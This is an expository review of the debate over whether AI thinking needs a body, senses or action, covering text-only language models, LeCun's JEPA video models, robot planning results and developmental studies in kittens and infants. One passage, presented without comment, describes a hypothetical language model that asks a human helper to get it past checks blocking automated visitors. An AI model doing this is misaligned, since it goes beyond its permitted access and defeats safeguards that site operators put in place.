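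Language models take in and produce text, and Chalmers's closest match for them is a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. After enough sentences about Obama, it could think about him, much as people think about Napoleon without having met him, because a causal chain connects Obama to the words through people who saw him. Understanding "red" would still be a problem. Chalmers compares the pure thinker/talker to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" expertly without knowing what red looks like.

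Chalmers concludes only that language models' lack of senses does not prove they can't think. He does not argue that they do, and he leaves other objections, such as those about consciousness, for separate discussion.

Chalmers also asks whether senses would improve a model's thinking. In humans they seem to, since picturing a problem can help to solve it. But when OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on standardised exams, the two versions scored about the same. Chalmers suspects that the small advantage from image training came from facts that were in the pictures but not in the text. He therefore expects that, in principle, a text-only model trained on a multimodal model's image data, all written out as text, would do equally well on questions put in words. This assumes that the two models are similar in size and design and that both are powerful enough, because a powerful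 model can translate between the two formats almost trivially.

That claim is about formats, and it doesn't imply that existing text contains enough information. A photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with three colour values for each, can be written as three million numbers, but people don't describe what they see that way. The claim also assumes a "powerful enough" model, and a weaker one might learn the same facts much more easily from pictures. And an agent that moves can choose what to look at next, an advantage that the comparison removes by giving both models the same data. Still, if Chalmers is right, a camera helps a machine to think by supplying information, and any other source of the same information would do as well.

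### Inheriting what other people found out

Most of what an educated adult knows came from other people. Few people have measured the distance to the moon or tested which wild mushrooms are poisonous. According to the inheritance argument, a model can also start from other people's results, because people with bodies have already looked at and handled things, worked out what their observations meant and written it down.

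Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) add in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that language passes on ways of categorizing the world as well as facts. Almost any child can learn a system of number words, though hardly anyone could invent one alone. Without number words, people struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if they live among others who count. A vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions, and Lupyan and colleagues think a powerful enough learner, human or artificial, acquires a compressed model of the world as humans perceive it from them.

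Part of the evidence for this view comes from people who lack language. Deaf children who have no contact with a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some wordless reasoning puzzles. In experiments, people learn a new category more easily when it has a name, and find it harder to learn rules when something interferes with their use of language.

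Brain scans seem to be evidence against the view that text is enough. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues found that the brain's language regions are not active while people do arithmetic or think about other minds. They concluded that language is for communicating and that thought is independent of it. Lupyan and colleagues reply that a skill can become separate in the brain after language has helped to build it. That seems right, though Piaget could have made the same argument that algebra becomes separate from using the hands after using the hands has helped to build it.

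The deaf children could see, grasp and run about, so the evidence suggests that sensing and moving are not sufficient for some kinds of human reasoning. It doesn't show that they are unnecessary, because all the people in these studies had bodies. As a more direct test, Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at understanding other minds, though they might match the intelligence of other animals. To support their view, advocates of embodiment would need to find a network that has language but cannot reason because it has no senses.

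Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compares pretraining to evolution instead of schooling. In his October 2025 post "Animals vs Ghosts", he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A network with billions of weights needs a starting point, which animals get from evolution. Developers aren't going to re-run evolution, but they can use the vast number of documents on the internet to give a network a reasonable starting point, then train it further by reward.

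Andrej Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). The foal runs after its mother within minutes of birth. That is too little time to learn to run by trial and error, so most of the ability must be innate. The example challenges the view that each learner has to acquire its basic knowledge by sensing and acting for itself, because the foal inherits an ability that natural selection shaped as its ancestors ran.

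Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it must mostly contain a method for learning. Karpathy agreed that the genome must involve some "miraculous compression", but answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for solving problems and picking up new patterns in the model's input. He proposed removing much of the factual knowledge and keeping the rest, which he calls the cognitive core. If researchers managed this, it would be good evidence that text can supply the ability to think as well as facts.

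The analogy also has a weakness that Patel did not mention. Evolution selected zebras for their ability to run, and foals inherit that ability. A model trained on text inherits descriptions instead, and a description of running would do little to help a foal run. The comparison works better for reasoning, because a written proof is itself a piece of reasoning. Karpathy doesn't claim that text will produce an animal-like mind. He calls language models ghosts, a different kind of intelligence that imitates people, and in the same interview he complained that the models of the time were not multimodal enough.

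A more basic worry about inheritance is that a record is useful only to someone who can read it, and a new network can't read. We need a reason to expect that training will teach it what the text is about, and not just which words tend to go together.

### What prediction rewards

The third argument for text tries to give that reason. Suppose a training text describes someone who fills a three-litre jug, empties it into an empty five-litre jug, fills the small jug again and pours until the large one is full. The next sentence begins "The small jug now holds", and the next word is "one". A model that has learned only that some small number should follow might give "one" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39. A model that has tracked the water might give it 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. With jugs of five and eight litres, the answer would be two. A model could memorise the answer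 for each pair of jugs, but as the stories multiply, learning how pouring works takes less capacity.

A model can predict that "morning" often follows "Good" just by knowing which words tend to follow which. But Lupyan and colleagues argue that to predict recipes, quarrels and scientific findings, it has to learn the hidden structure that produced the text, including causes and effects. They paraphrase a social media post which says that ChatGPT does "whatever it takes" to predict the next token. James Somers made a related case in *The New Yorker*. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, Somers started from a definition of thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and noted that next-token prediction closely resembles this.

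But a model may need to learn very little, because training favours anything that lowers the loss, including shortcuts. In 2019, Niven and Kao tested BERT, an early Google language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When they added examples that negated one part of each argument, BERT's score fell to chance, because it had been picking answers by cue words. The jug argument explains why shortcuts should become less useful as texts grow more varied, but not how varied the texts must be before a model stops using a particular shortcut.

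Prediction also rewards a model only for learning things that affect what people write. If everyone knows that a wet plate is slippery, few will mention it, and the model gets little practice with that fact. Writers may also be mistaken or lying, and the best predictor of a flat-earth forum would predict flat-earth opinions. The argument therefore supports the view that good prediction encourages a model to represent both the world and the people describing it, but does not guarantee that either representation is complete.

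### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument against the view that text is enough is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

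The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it repeats what B said in similar-sounding conversations, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller entered a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

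The story rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs each expression in $E$ with the communicative intents in $I$ that people can use it for. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. Text supplies only the expressions, so they conclude that no amount of it can teach the relation. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises researchers who cite it as a finding about how particular models perform.

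But Bender and Koller also claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The jug argument applies here. A pocket calculator can add pairs of numbers that nobody has added before because it uses a rule, without memorising any sums. If text contains enough regularities for a learner to find the rules for ropes and levers, it can answer new questions about catapults too.

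The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model. It has only heard two people chatting, while a model's training text covers botany, engineering and bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that quantity doesn't matter, since more form is still only form. This is a fair reply about what the words refer to, but a weak one about whether A gets good advice, because any current chatbot can say something sensible about the bear. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to cover later systems such as GPT-4, but their training has included human feedback and often images. Bender and Koller allow that a system with such extra signals might learn some meaning, so the success of today's chatbots doesn't refute their claim about pure text.

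Bender and Koller make a similar concession about programming. Their second thought experiment is about a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They argue that it couldn't learn to execute code. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests, which list inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller answered that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret these. But the correct outputs are also text that the model has to predict, so ordinary training already rewards the model for getting them right. Other kinds of text also contain something like tests, for example when a recipe describes how the dough should look after ten minutes.

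The remaining question is whether words learned from text alone can refer to things. Bender and Koller say that if someone showed the octopus a row of objects, it could not pick out the coconut. Chalmers would say that its word "coconut" can still refer to coconuts, because the people who used the word were talking about them. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the answer depends on the theory of meaning. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. A model might have something like the sense even if it lacks the reference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that researchers can map the vectors of text-trained models onto those of image-trained ones closely enough to find the right visual concept from the word. With such a map, the octopus could pick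 out the coconut, but if people had to supply matched words and pictures to make the map, it would not be relying on text alone.

A recent mathematical result appears to favour the octopus's critics. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, consider a listener who receives an utterance $U$ without its context $C$ and tries to recover the speaker's intended meaning $M$. The listener's uncertainty has two parts:

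$$H(M\mid U) = H(M\mid U,C) + I(M;C\mid U)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context. The second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles. About a fifth of the lines leave out a pronoun, as when a speaker asks "have chewing gum?" and means "do you have chewing gum?" The task was to name the pronoun. They calculated that no method could score above about 93 percent. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85 percent. Small networks that took the internal states of six models as input did little better than the rule, whether or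 not the models had been trained on images.

A human given one line of subtitles without the scene would face the same limit. It comes from what the message omits, whatever kind of mind receives it, which is presumably why training on images didn't help. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a language model often has. So the theorem is good evidence that isolated sentences lose information, but it gives no special reason to think that a reader needs a body.

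### Is a model's knowledge "skin-deep"?

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun are willing to say that language models understand things, but they think the understanding is shallow because language carries only a small part of what people know. A musical score leaves out much of what is in a recording, and neither gives anyone the skill to play. Words work well for describing objects, properties and relations, but poorly for irregular shapes, the workings of a complicated mechanism, or the movements of a surfer. People can get by with few words because they share knowledge of the world that they don't have to state. A model has only the words, so they argue that its common sense is "always skin-deep".

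Browning and LeCun concede much of the argument about prediction. They accept that a model has to learn to solve word problems and explain jokes to predict well, because most puzzles have few right answers and endless wrong ones. But they deny that this will ever amount to human intelligence, even if training continues "until the heat death of the universe".

That is a claim in principle, but several of their supporting examples were about the systems of 2022. They said that models could remember only about a paragraph, and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models can take in whole books and do much harder mathematics than division. The examples were evidence of shallow understanding at the time, so the fact that they no longer hold should count as some evidence for the view that text is enough. LeCun has not been persuaded. In April 2026 he told an audience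 that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

The claim about surfing still looks right, and Chalmers agrees that text leaves out a lot of bodily skill. But if thinking means inference and planning, Browning and LeCun need to show that these depend on what text leaves out. They point out that crows, octopuses and apes are intelligent without language. This shows that language isn't necessary for intelligence, but language could still be enough for it.

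### Stephen Hawking and the missing body

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that the four define general intelligence as competence across many fields, with depth in each, and try to separate what it requires from what humans merely happen to have. They describe three levels of evidence: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert, and making revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the first two.

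Some critics reject this use of performance as evidence. Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that good results on individual tasks are not the same as intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text is enough to explain what they do, and that only something the mechanism can't explain would be evidence of general intelligence. That standard seems impossible for any machine to meet. A mathematician would still have reasoned through a proof even if a complete account of the neurons in their brain could explain every word of it.

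Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no bodies by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. He interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They infer that general intelligence does not require the ability to move.

The example works against the claim that a thinker must be able to move at the time of thinking. But Hawking could see and hear, and he had an ordinary childhood of walking and handling things before doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease at 21. Someone who holds that a thinker must have sensed and moved at some earlier time, as the sense-thought thesis allows, can accept everything Chen and colleagues say about him. A closer human parallel to a text-only model would be someone who lacked movement or a major sense from birth.

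## The views that ask for sensory data or interaction but not a body

Several well-known AI researchers think machines need something that text leaves out but can get it without a body. Some would have machines watch large amounts of video. Others would have them act and observe the results, which a program can do entirely within a computer.

### LeCun and the four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, quit as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he spent at least ten years trying to make machines learn by predicting video. He had hoped that a system that could predict what happens next in a video would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He says he was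 surprised when prediction worked so well for text instead.

LeCun wants machines to have an internal world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the machine might take. The machine can then plan by searching for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. He argues that a pure language model can't plan this way because it produces a likely continuation without searching for the best one. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. The method still works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. His objection is stronger for plans about physical things, where checking an answer requires a good prediction of what would happen.

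LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes per second} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

In a July 2026 talk he compared this with all the text on the internet, which is also roughly $10^{14}$ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. That headline overstates the comparison, since the two totals are about equal. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that the child has seen "as much training data as the biggest LLMs".

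The usual reply is that a large number of bytes can contain little usable information. At 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at a ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as 12,000 novels, and learns very little. The signal from the eyes changes only slightly from one moment to the next, so most of it is repetition. Text is repetitive too, but its writers have already picked out what seemed worth recording. In LeCun's defence, repetition can help a learner. A child may learn that a cup is a single object by seeing it from many angles.

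There is no agreed way to count the useful part of either total. The calculation is decent evidence that enough sensory data exists to train a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine needs such data. If the totals are about equal, quantity can't explain why the child can pour milk and the language model can do algebra. The content of the data or the way the learner uses it must matter more.

### Prediction without pixels

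A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't show what will come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun wants the machine to find its own summary of a scene and predict that instead. The ideal gas law uses a similar kind of summary, since it relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume while ignoring where each molecule is.

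He calls the method a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. (An embedding is a vector that represents some input.) Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video that trains as follows:

1. Software cuts a short clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
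3. Another network, the predictor, takes these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the vectors for the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden blocks, and supplies the target vectors.
5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predictions and the targets.

In symbols, training looks for

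$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y} \; \lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

$x$ is the visible part of the clip and $y$ is the whole clip. $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ is the predictor, and $\Delta_y$ marks where the hidden blocks were. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, taken only over the hidden blocks. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.8), the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

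The encoder could give every block the same vector. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent this, the training program sets the copy's weights $\bar\theta$ to a running average of the encoder's recent weights, so the targets change slowly. The symbol "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the program does not adjust the copy directly to make the targets easier to predict.

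The encoder can therefore drop unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving ball. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites some independent support for this idea. One study of video models found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, makes their internal vectors informative about actions.

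### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The training used no text and no record of anyone's actions. To test the encoder, they trained small classifiers on its vectors. It scored 77.3 percent on a test of recognising movements. In another test, the system predicted what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous best system.

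Watching had not taught the system to predict the effect of a particular robot arm movement. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. They described each action with seven numbers giving the changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The predictor learned to predict the vectors for the next frame from an action and the vectors for the current frame.

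A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system simulates 800 possible actions in its world model, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and samples new actions similar to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes one move, the camera takes another picture, and the planning starts again.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate robot recordings. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory, and the success rates below are averages across the two.

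| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video, was also tested in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up an object and place it. This supports LeCun's claim that generating every detail is a poor way to plan, though Cosmos was so slow that it evaluated only a tenth as many possible actions as V-JEPA 2.

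The results count against the claim that a learner must act for itself to discover the consequences of actions. V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings of a robot controlled by people, much as a reader learns from other people's reports, and never chose an action during training. But the tasks were simple, and for picking and placing, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate steps, so the system didn't have to work out that grasping comes before carrying. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

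Meta's 2026 successor does without the intermediate photographs. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept a newer video encoder fixed and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights. They used 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded action, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. The prediction error fell with the amount of computing $C$ according to

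$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

where $E$ is the error that more computing would not remove and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the errors of the two largest well. It also implied that the largest were already close to $E$, so further growth on the same data would bring little. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered $E$ itself.

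In simulation, models gained abilities in a definite order. They could move the arm to a position after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and do so while holding an object after about three times as many. Avoiding an obstacle took between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, and pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$. Piaget's infants similarly repeated actions on their own bodies before they experimented with objects. But the models may have followed this order only because a robot's arm moves in nearly every clip, while its contacts with objects are brief and hard to predict.

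On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67 percent of trials and lifted them in 50 percent, but completed pick-and-place tasks in only 27 percent. Two vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions, did better at pick-and-place and worse at the other tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn that the systems differed too much for a direct comparison. The low pick-and-place score still suggests that V-JEPA 2 had relied on intermediate photographs for much of its planning.

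LeCun no longer argues for observation alone, if he ever did. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes combining learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B). A system that only observes can use huge datasets, but it struggles to distinguish causes from correlations and can't choose what to look at next. Learning from action addresses both problems but usually takes an enormous number of attempts, especially for a body with hundreds of ways to move. The paper suggests that observation can reduce the number of attempts by supplying a compact description of the world and a model for predicting it.

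LeCun uses babies in high chairs as an example of learning by both watching and acting. At about eight months, they repeatedly throw toys on the floor, which he interprets as an experiment to find out whether everything falls. They have already seen many things fall by then, so if he is right, they had a question that they could not answer by watching but could answer by acting. He also points out that astronomers predict the motion of the planets very well without being able to move them. Whether a learner needs to act therefore seems to depend on what it is trying to learn.

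### Li and spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current era of neural networks. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she writes that the next frontier of AI is spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason and act in three-dimensional space. According to The Decoder, she considers language models brilliant with text but nearly blind to physical space.

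Li has since written that language models learn the statistical structure of text but miss the structure of space and time, which world models learn (essay quoted in ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Her examples include how objects respond to force and how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. Her company, World Labs, builds world models. In July 2026 it announced that it had bought SceniX, whose founders work on simulations for training robots, according to *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026).

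Li's position is easier to defend than LeCun's because it claims less. According to People Managing People, she told a conference that spatial intelligence is a different category of problem, not a replacement for language models. If so, a machine that can't picture the far side of a garden might still be good at law or algebra. Pictures may not be necessary even for the garden, since by Chalmers's argument about formats a surveyor's list of coordinates would work as well. But a system that has to work out the shape of a garden from a few photographs probably needs something like the training Li proposes.

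### Silver and Sutton: learning from results

David Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think the most important thing is for a machine to learn from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argue that imitating people can bring a machine to a competent human level across many tasks but probably not far beyond it, because existing human data doesn't include theorems and inventions that no one has come up with yet.

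"Welcome to the Era of Experience," by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes four changes to AI systems. A machine should learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It should act on its surroundings and not just talk to people. Its rewards should come from the results of its actions, and it should reason in whatever way works, even if no human thinks like that. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is judging the cake in advance, while a person who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a result. A machine that learns only from the expert's judgment can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes.

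Silver and Sutton's view does not require a body, since they count running code, using a website and operating a telescope remotely as actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in software that checks whether a proof is valid. The outcome of each check was a result in their sense because it did not depend on anyone's opinion.

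AlphaProof is good evidence that a machine can improve its reasoning by acting, without seeing or touching anything. The gap between this position and the view that text is enough has narrowed, because language models now get practice like AlphaProof's in their later training. Someone who says that text is enough could mean text plus this practice, and Silver and Sutton would then disagree with them mainly about how much of the learning should come from practice.

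They also warn that a machine without contact with the world will become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. They suggest that a machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits, and would need experiments to learn better. But somebody else can supply the observations. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. And a thinker that never goes beyond what people know can still draw inferences and make plans, as most people do. The echo-chamber argument is about discovery, and it is much stronger for chemistry than for mathematics.

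Silver is now trying a more extreme version at Ineffable Intelligence, which he left Google DeepMind to found (Fortune, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. Success would show that inheriting human knowledge through text is convenient but unnecessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system would also lack the head start that evolution gives even newborn animals.

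### Ma and Narayanan: grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) makes the most direct argument for a middle position. It defines embodiment as presence in the physical world, which is narrower than this report's definition because it excludes simulated bodies. It defines grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols, and intelligence as the combination of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. The paper argues that a machine can have all four without a body but needs grounding for all except prediction.

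Ma and Narayanan make an exception for prediction because language models predict text extremely well, and they take this to show that statistics are enough. The example is weaker than they suggest because they leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. If it can, a language model is not an example of prediction without grounding.

Ma and Narayanan argue that motivation requires grounding because a machine with a goal has to rank some states above others, and symbols alone contain no such ranking. But a chess program ranks positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and the rules of chess define winning. Ma and Narayanan themselves cite chess and Go programs as learners that succeed without bodies. If the rules of a game count as something outside the symbols, then grounding is easy to get, and a language model that trains against a proof checker has it too.

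Their argument about causes is their most important and least certain. They hold that a machine has to act, observe the effect and adjust, and that without such interaction a program could not generalise beyond its training. They cite language models that perform better with software tools as evidence, but this shows that interaction helps, not that it is necessary. People can learn about causes without experimenting themselves, as when they read that smoking causes cancer. Experiments that compare learners that act with learners that only watch are a better test of the claim than an argument from the definition of a cause.

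Learning from experience requires interaction almost by definition, if experience means trying things and seeing how they turn out. It also requires a way to tell good results from bad, so Ma and Narayanan reuse their argument about motivation. Decades of reinforcement learning in games support their claim that the environment can be digital.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. To show that it doesn't require a body, they need to show only that their four properties add up to intelligence and that a machine without a body can have them. They make a good case for this. To show that intelligence requires grounding, they would have to show that it is impossible without at least one of the properties that need grounding. They check the four properties against five published definitions of intelligence and argue that prediction alone would satisfy none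 of those definitions. But if we judge thinking by what it does, a theorem prover with no goals of its own can do some of it.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate their position with a language model that has to earn money online. It sells bug fixes and small programs, keeps notes in files, compares what each activity earns, and asks a human helper to get it past checks that block automated visitors. The model doesn't need a body of its own for this task, though its helper has one. Ma and Narayanan also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for how things fall, but they argue that a machine can be intelligent without that intuition. They may have conceded too much, since V-JEPA 2 acquired a little physical intuition from video and data from someone else's robot.

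### What each position predicts

The positions disagree about facts as well as definitions, so evidence can favour some over others. The table sets out what each one requires for general thinking (or, for Li, thinking about space) and what it leads one to expect on six disputed points. Transfer means improvement on one kind of task from training on another. Few of these researchers have made a forecast on every point, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

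| | A body is needed | Text is enough | LeCun | Li | Silver and Sutton | Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensory data** | Required | Not required | Required | Required | Any observations, including digital ones | Any input from the surroundings |
| **Action** | Required | Not required | Required for planning, though recordings may do | Required, real or simulated | Required, real or digital | Required, real or digital |
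| **Physical body** | Required, though many accept a simulated one | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Human development** | Children who cannot move or explore reason worse | Lack of language does more harm than lack of movement | Children learn much by watching before they can act | Experience of space shapes later thinking | Children learn mainly from the results of what they do | Interaction matters, whatever form it takes |
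| **Knowledge gained from text** | Words without a real grasp of things | Most of what people know, including much about the perceived world | Broad but shallow | Poor on space and movement | Up to the human level but not far beyond | Good prediction, perhaps without meaning |
| **Reasoning without infant abilities** | Fails on unfamiliar problems | Can be fully general | Good in mathematics and code, poor in the physical world | Good in language, poor in space | Can be strong after practice with real results | Possible, since physical intuition is optional |
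| **Gains from images** | Small without action | Small, and limited to facts missing from text | Large, if the system predicts summaries and not pixels | Large on spatial tasks | Small compared with gains from acting | Helpful but not essential |
| **Gains from acting** | Large, especially with a body | Small once the text is rich enough | Large, after much watching | Large on spatial tasks | Large, even in software | Large, even in software |
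| **Transfer in robots** | Robot training improves general reasoning | Knowledge from text improves robots | Video greatly reduces the robot data needed | Skills learned in simulated spaces carry over to real ones | Practice beats imitation of people | Digital skill need not bring physical skill |

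## What happens in animals and people when movement or senses are missing

If reasoning develops from sensing and moving, people or animals that have missed some of the normal experience of either should reason worse. Because it would be unethical to test this by stopping a child from moving, researchers have instead experimented on animals, given babies extra practice, and studied people who cannot move or sense in some of the usual ways.

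### The kitten carousel

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein put ten pairs of kittens on a carousel, one pair at a time. One kitten wore a harness and walked in a circle. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end of the carousel's bar, and the basket moved whenever the walker did. The surrounding wall had stripes, so both kittens saw much the same changing scene, but only the walker caused the changes. Eight of the pairs lived in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old, then spent three hours a day on the carousel and the rest of the time in the dark.

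When Held and Hein lowered the walkers towards a table, they stretched out their paws to meet the surface, but the riders did not. Held and Hein also tested both groups on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. The walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders chose more or less at random.

The two kittens in a pair saw nearly the same things, so the experiment is strong evidence that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight. But Held and Hein didn't test whether the riders could remember or solve problems, and the riders caught up after two days of running around in a lit room. Riding may also have done more harm than a lack of practice alone, since a rider that moved its legs saw no matching change in the scene and could have learned to ignore what it saw.

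### Crawling, heights and hidden toys

Human babies also become wary of drops after they start to move around. Joseph Campos and colleagues reported in *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992) that experience of moving predicted this wariness among babies of the same age. Babies who could not yet crawl showed it if they had practised in a wheeled walker. One baby with an orthopaedic disability showed none while he was unable to get around. In one of the group's studies, between 30 and 50 percent of babies avoided the deep side of a visual cliff after 11 days of crawling, compared with 60 to 80 percent after 41 days, regardless of the age at which they started crawling.

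In their review *Travel Broadens the Mind* (2000), Campos and colleagues argued that crawling sets off a wide range of mental changes. Their evidence included the A-not-B test, in which younger babies search for a toy in its old hiding place. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes the main comparison, in which eight-and-a-half-month-old babies who crawled on hands and knees or had used a walker did better than babies of the same age who had done neither. Another experiment, with babies about seven and a half months old, found no advantage in the first four weeks of moving about. This suggests that experience of moving matters and that crawlers aren't simply more mature. Campos's group also followed babies with spina bifida, who started crawling late, and found that their searching improved after they began to crawl.

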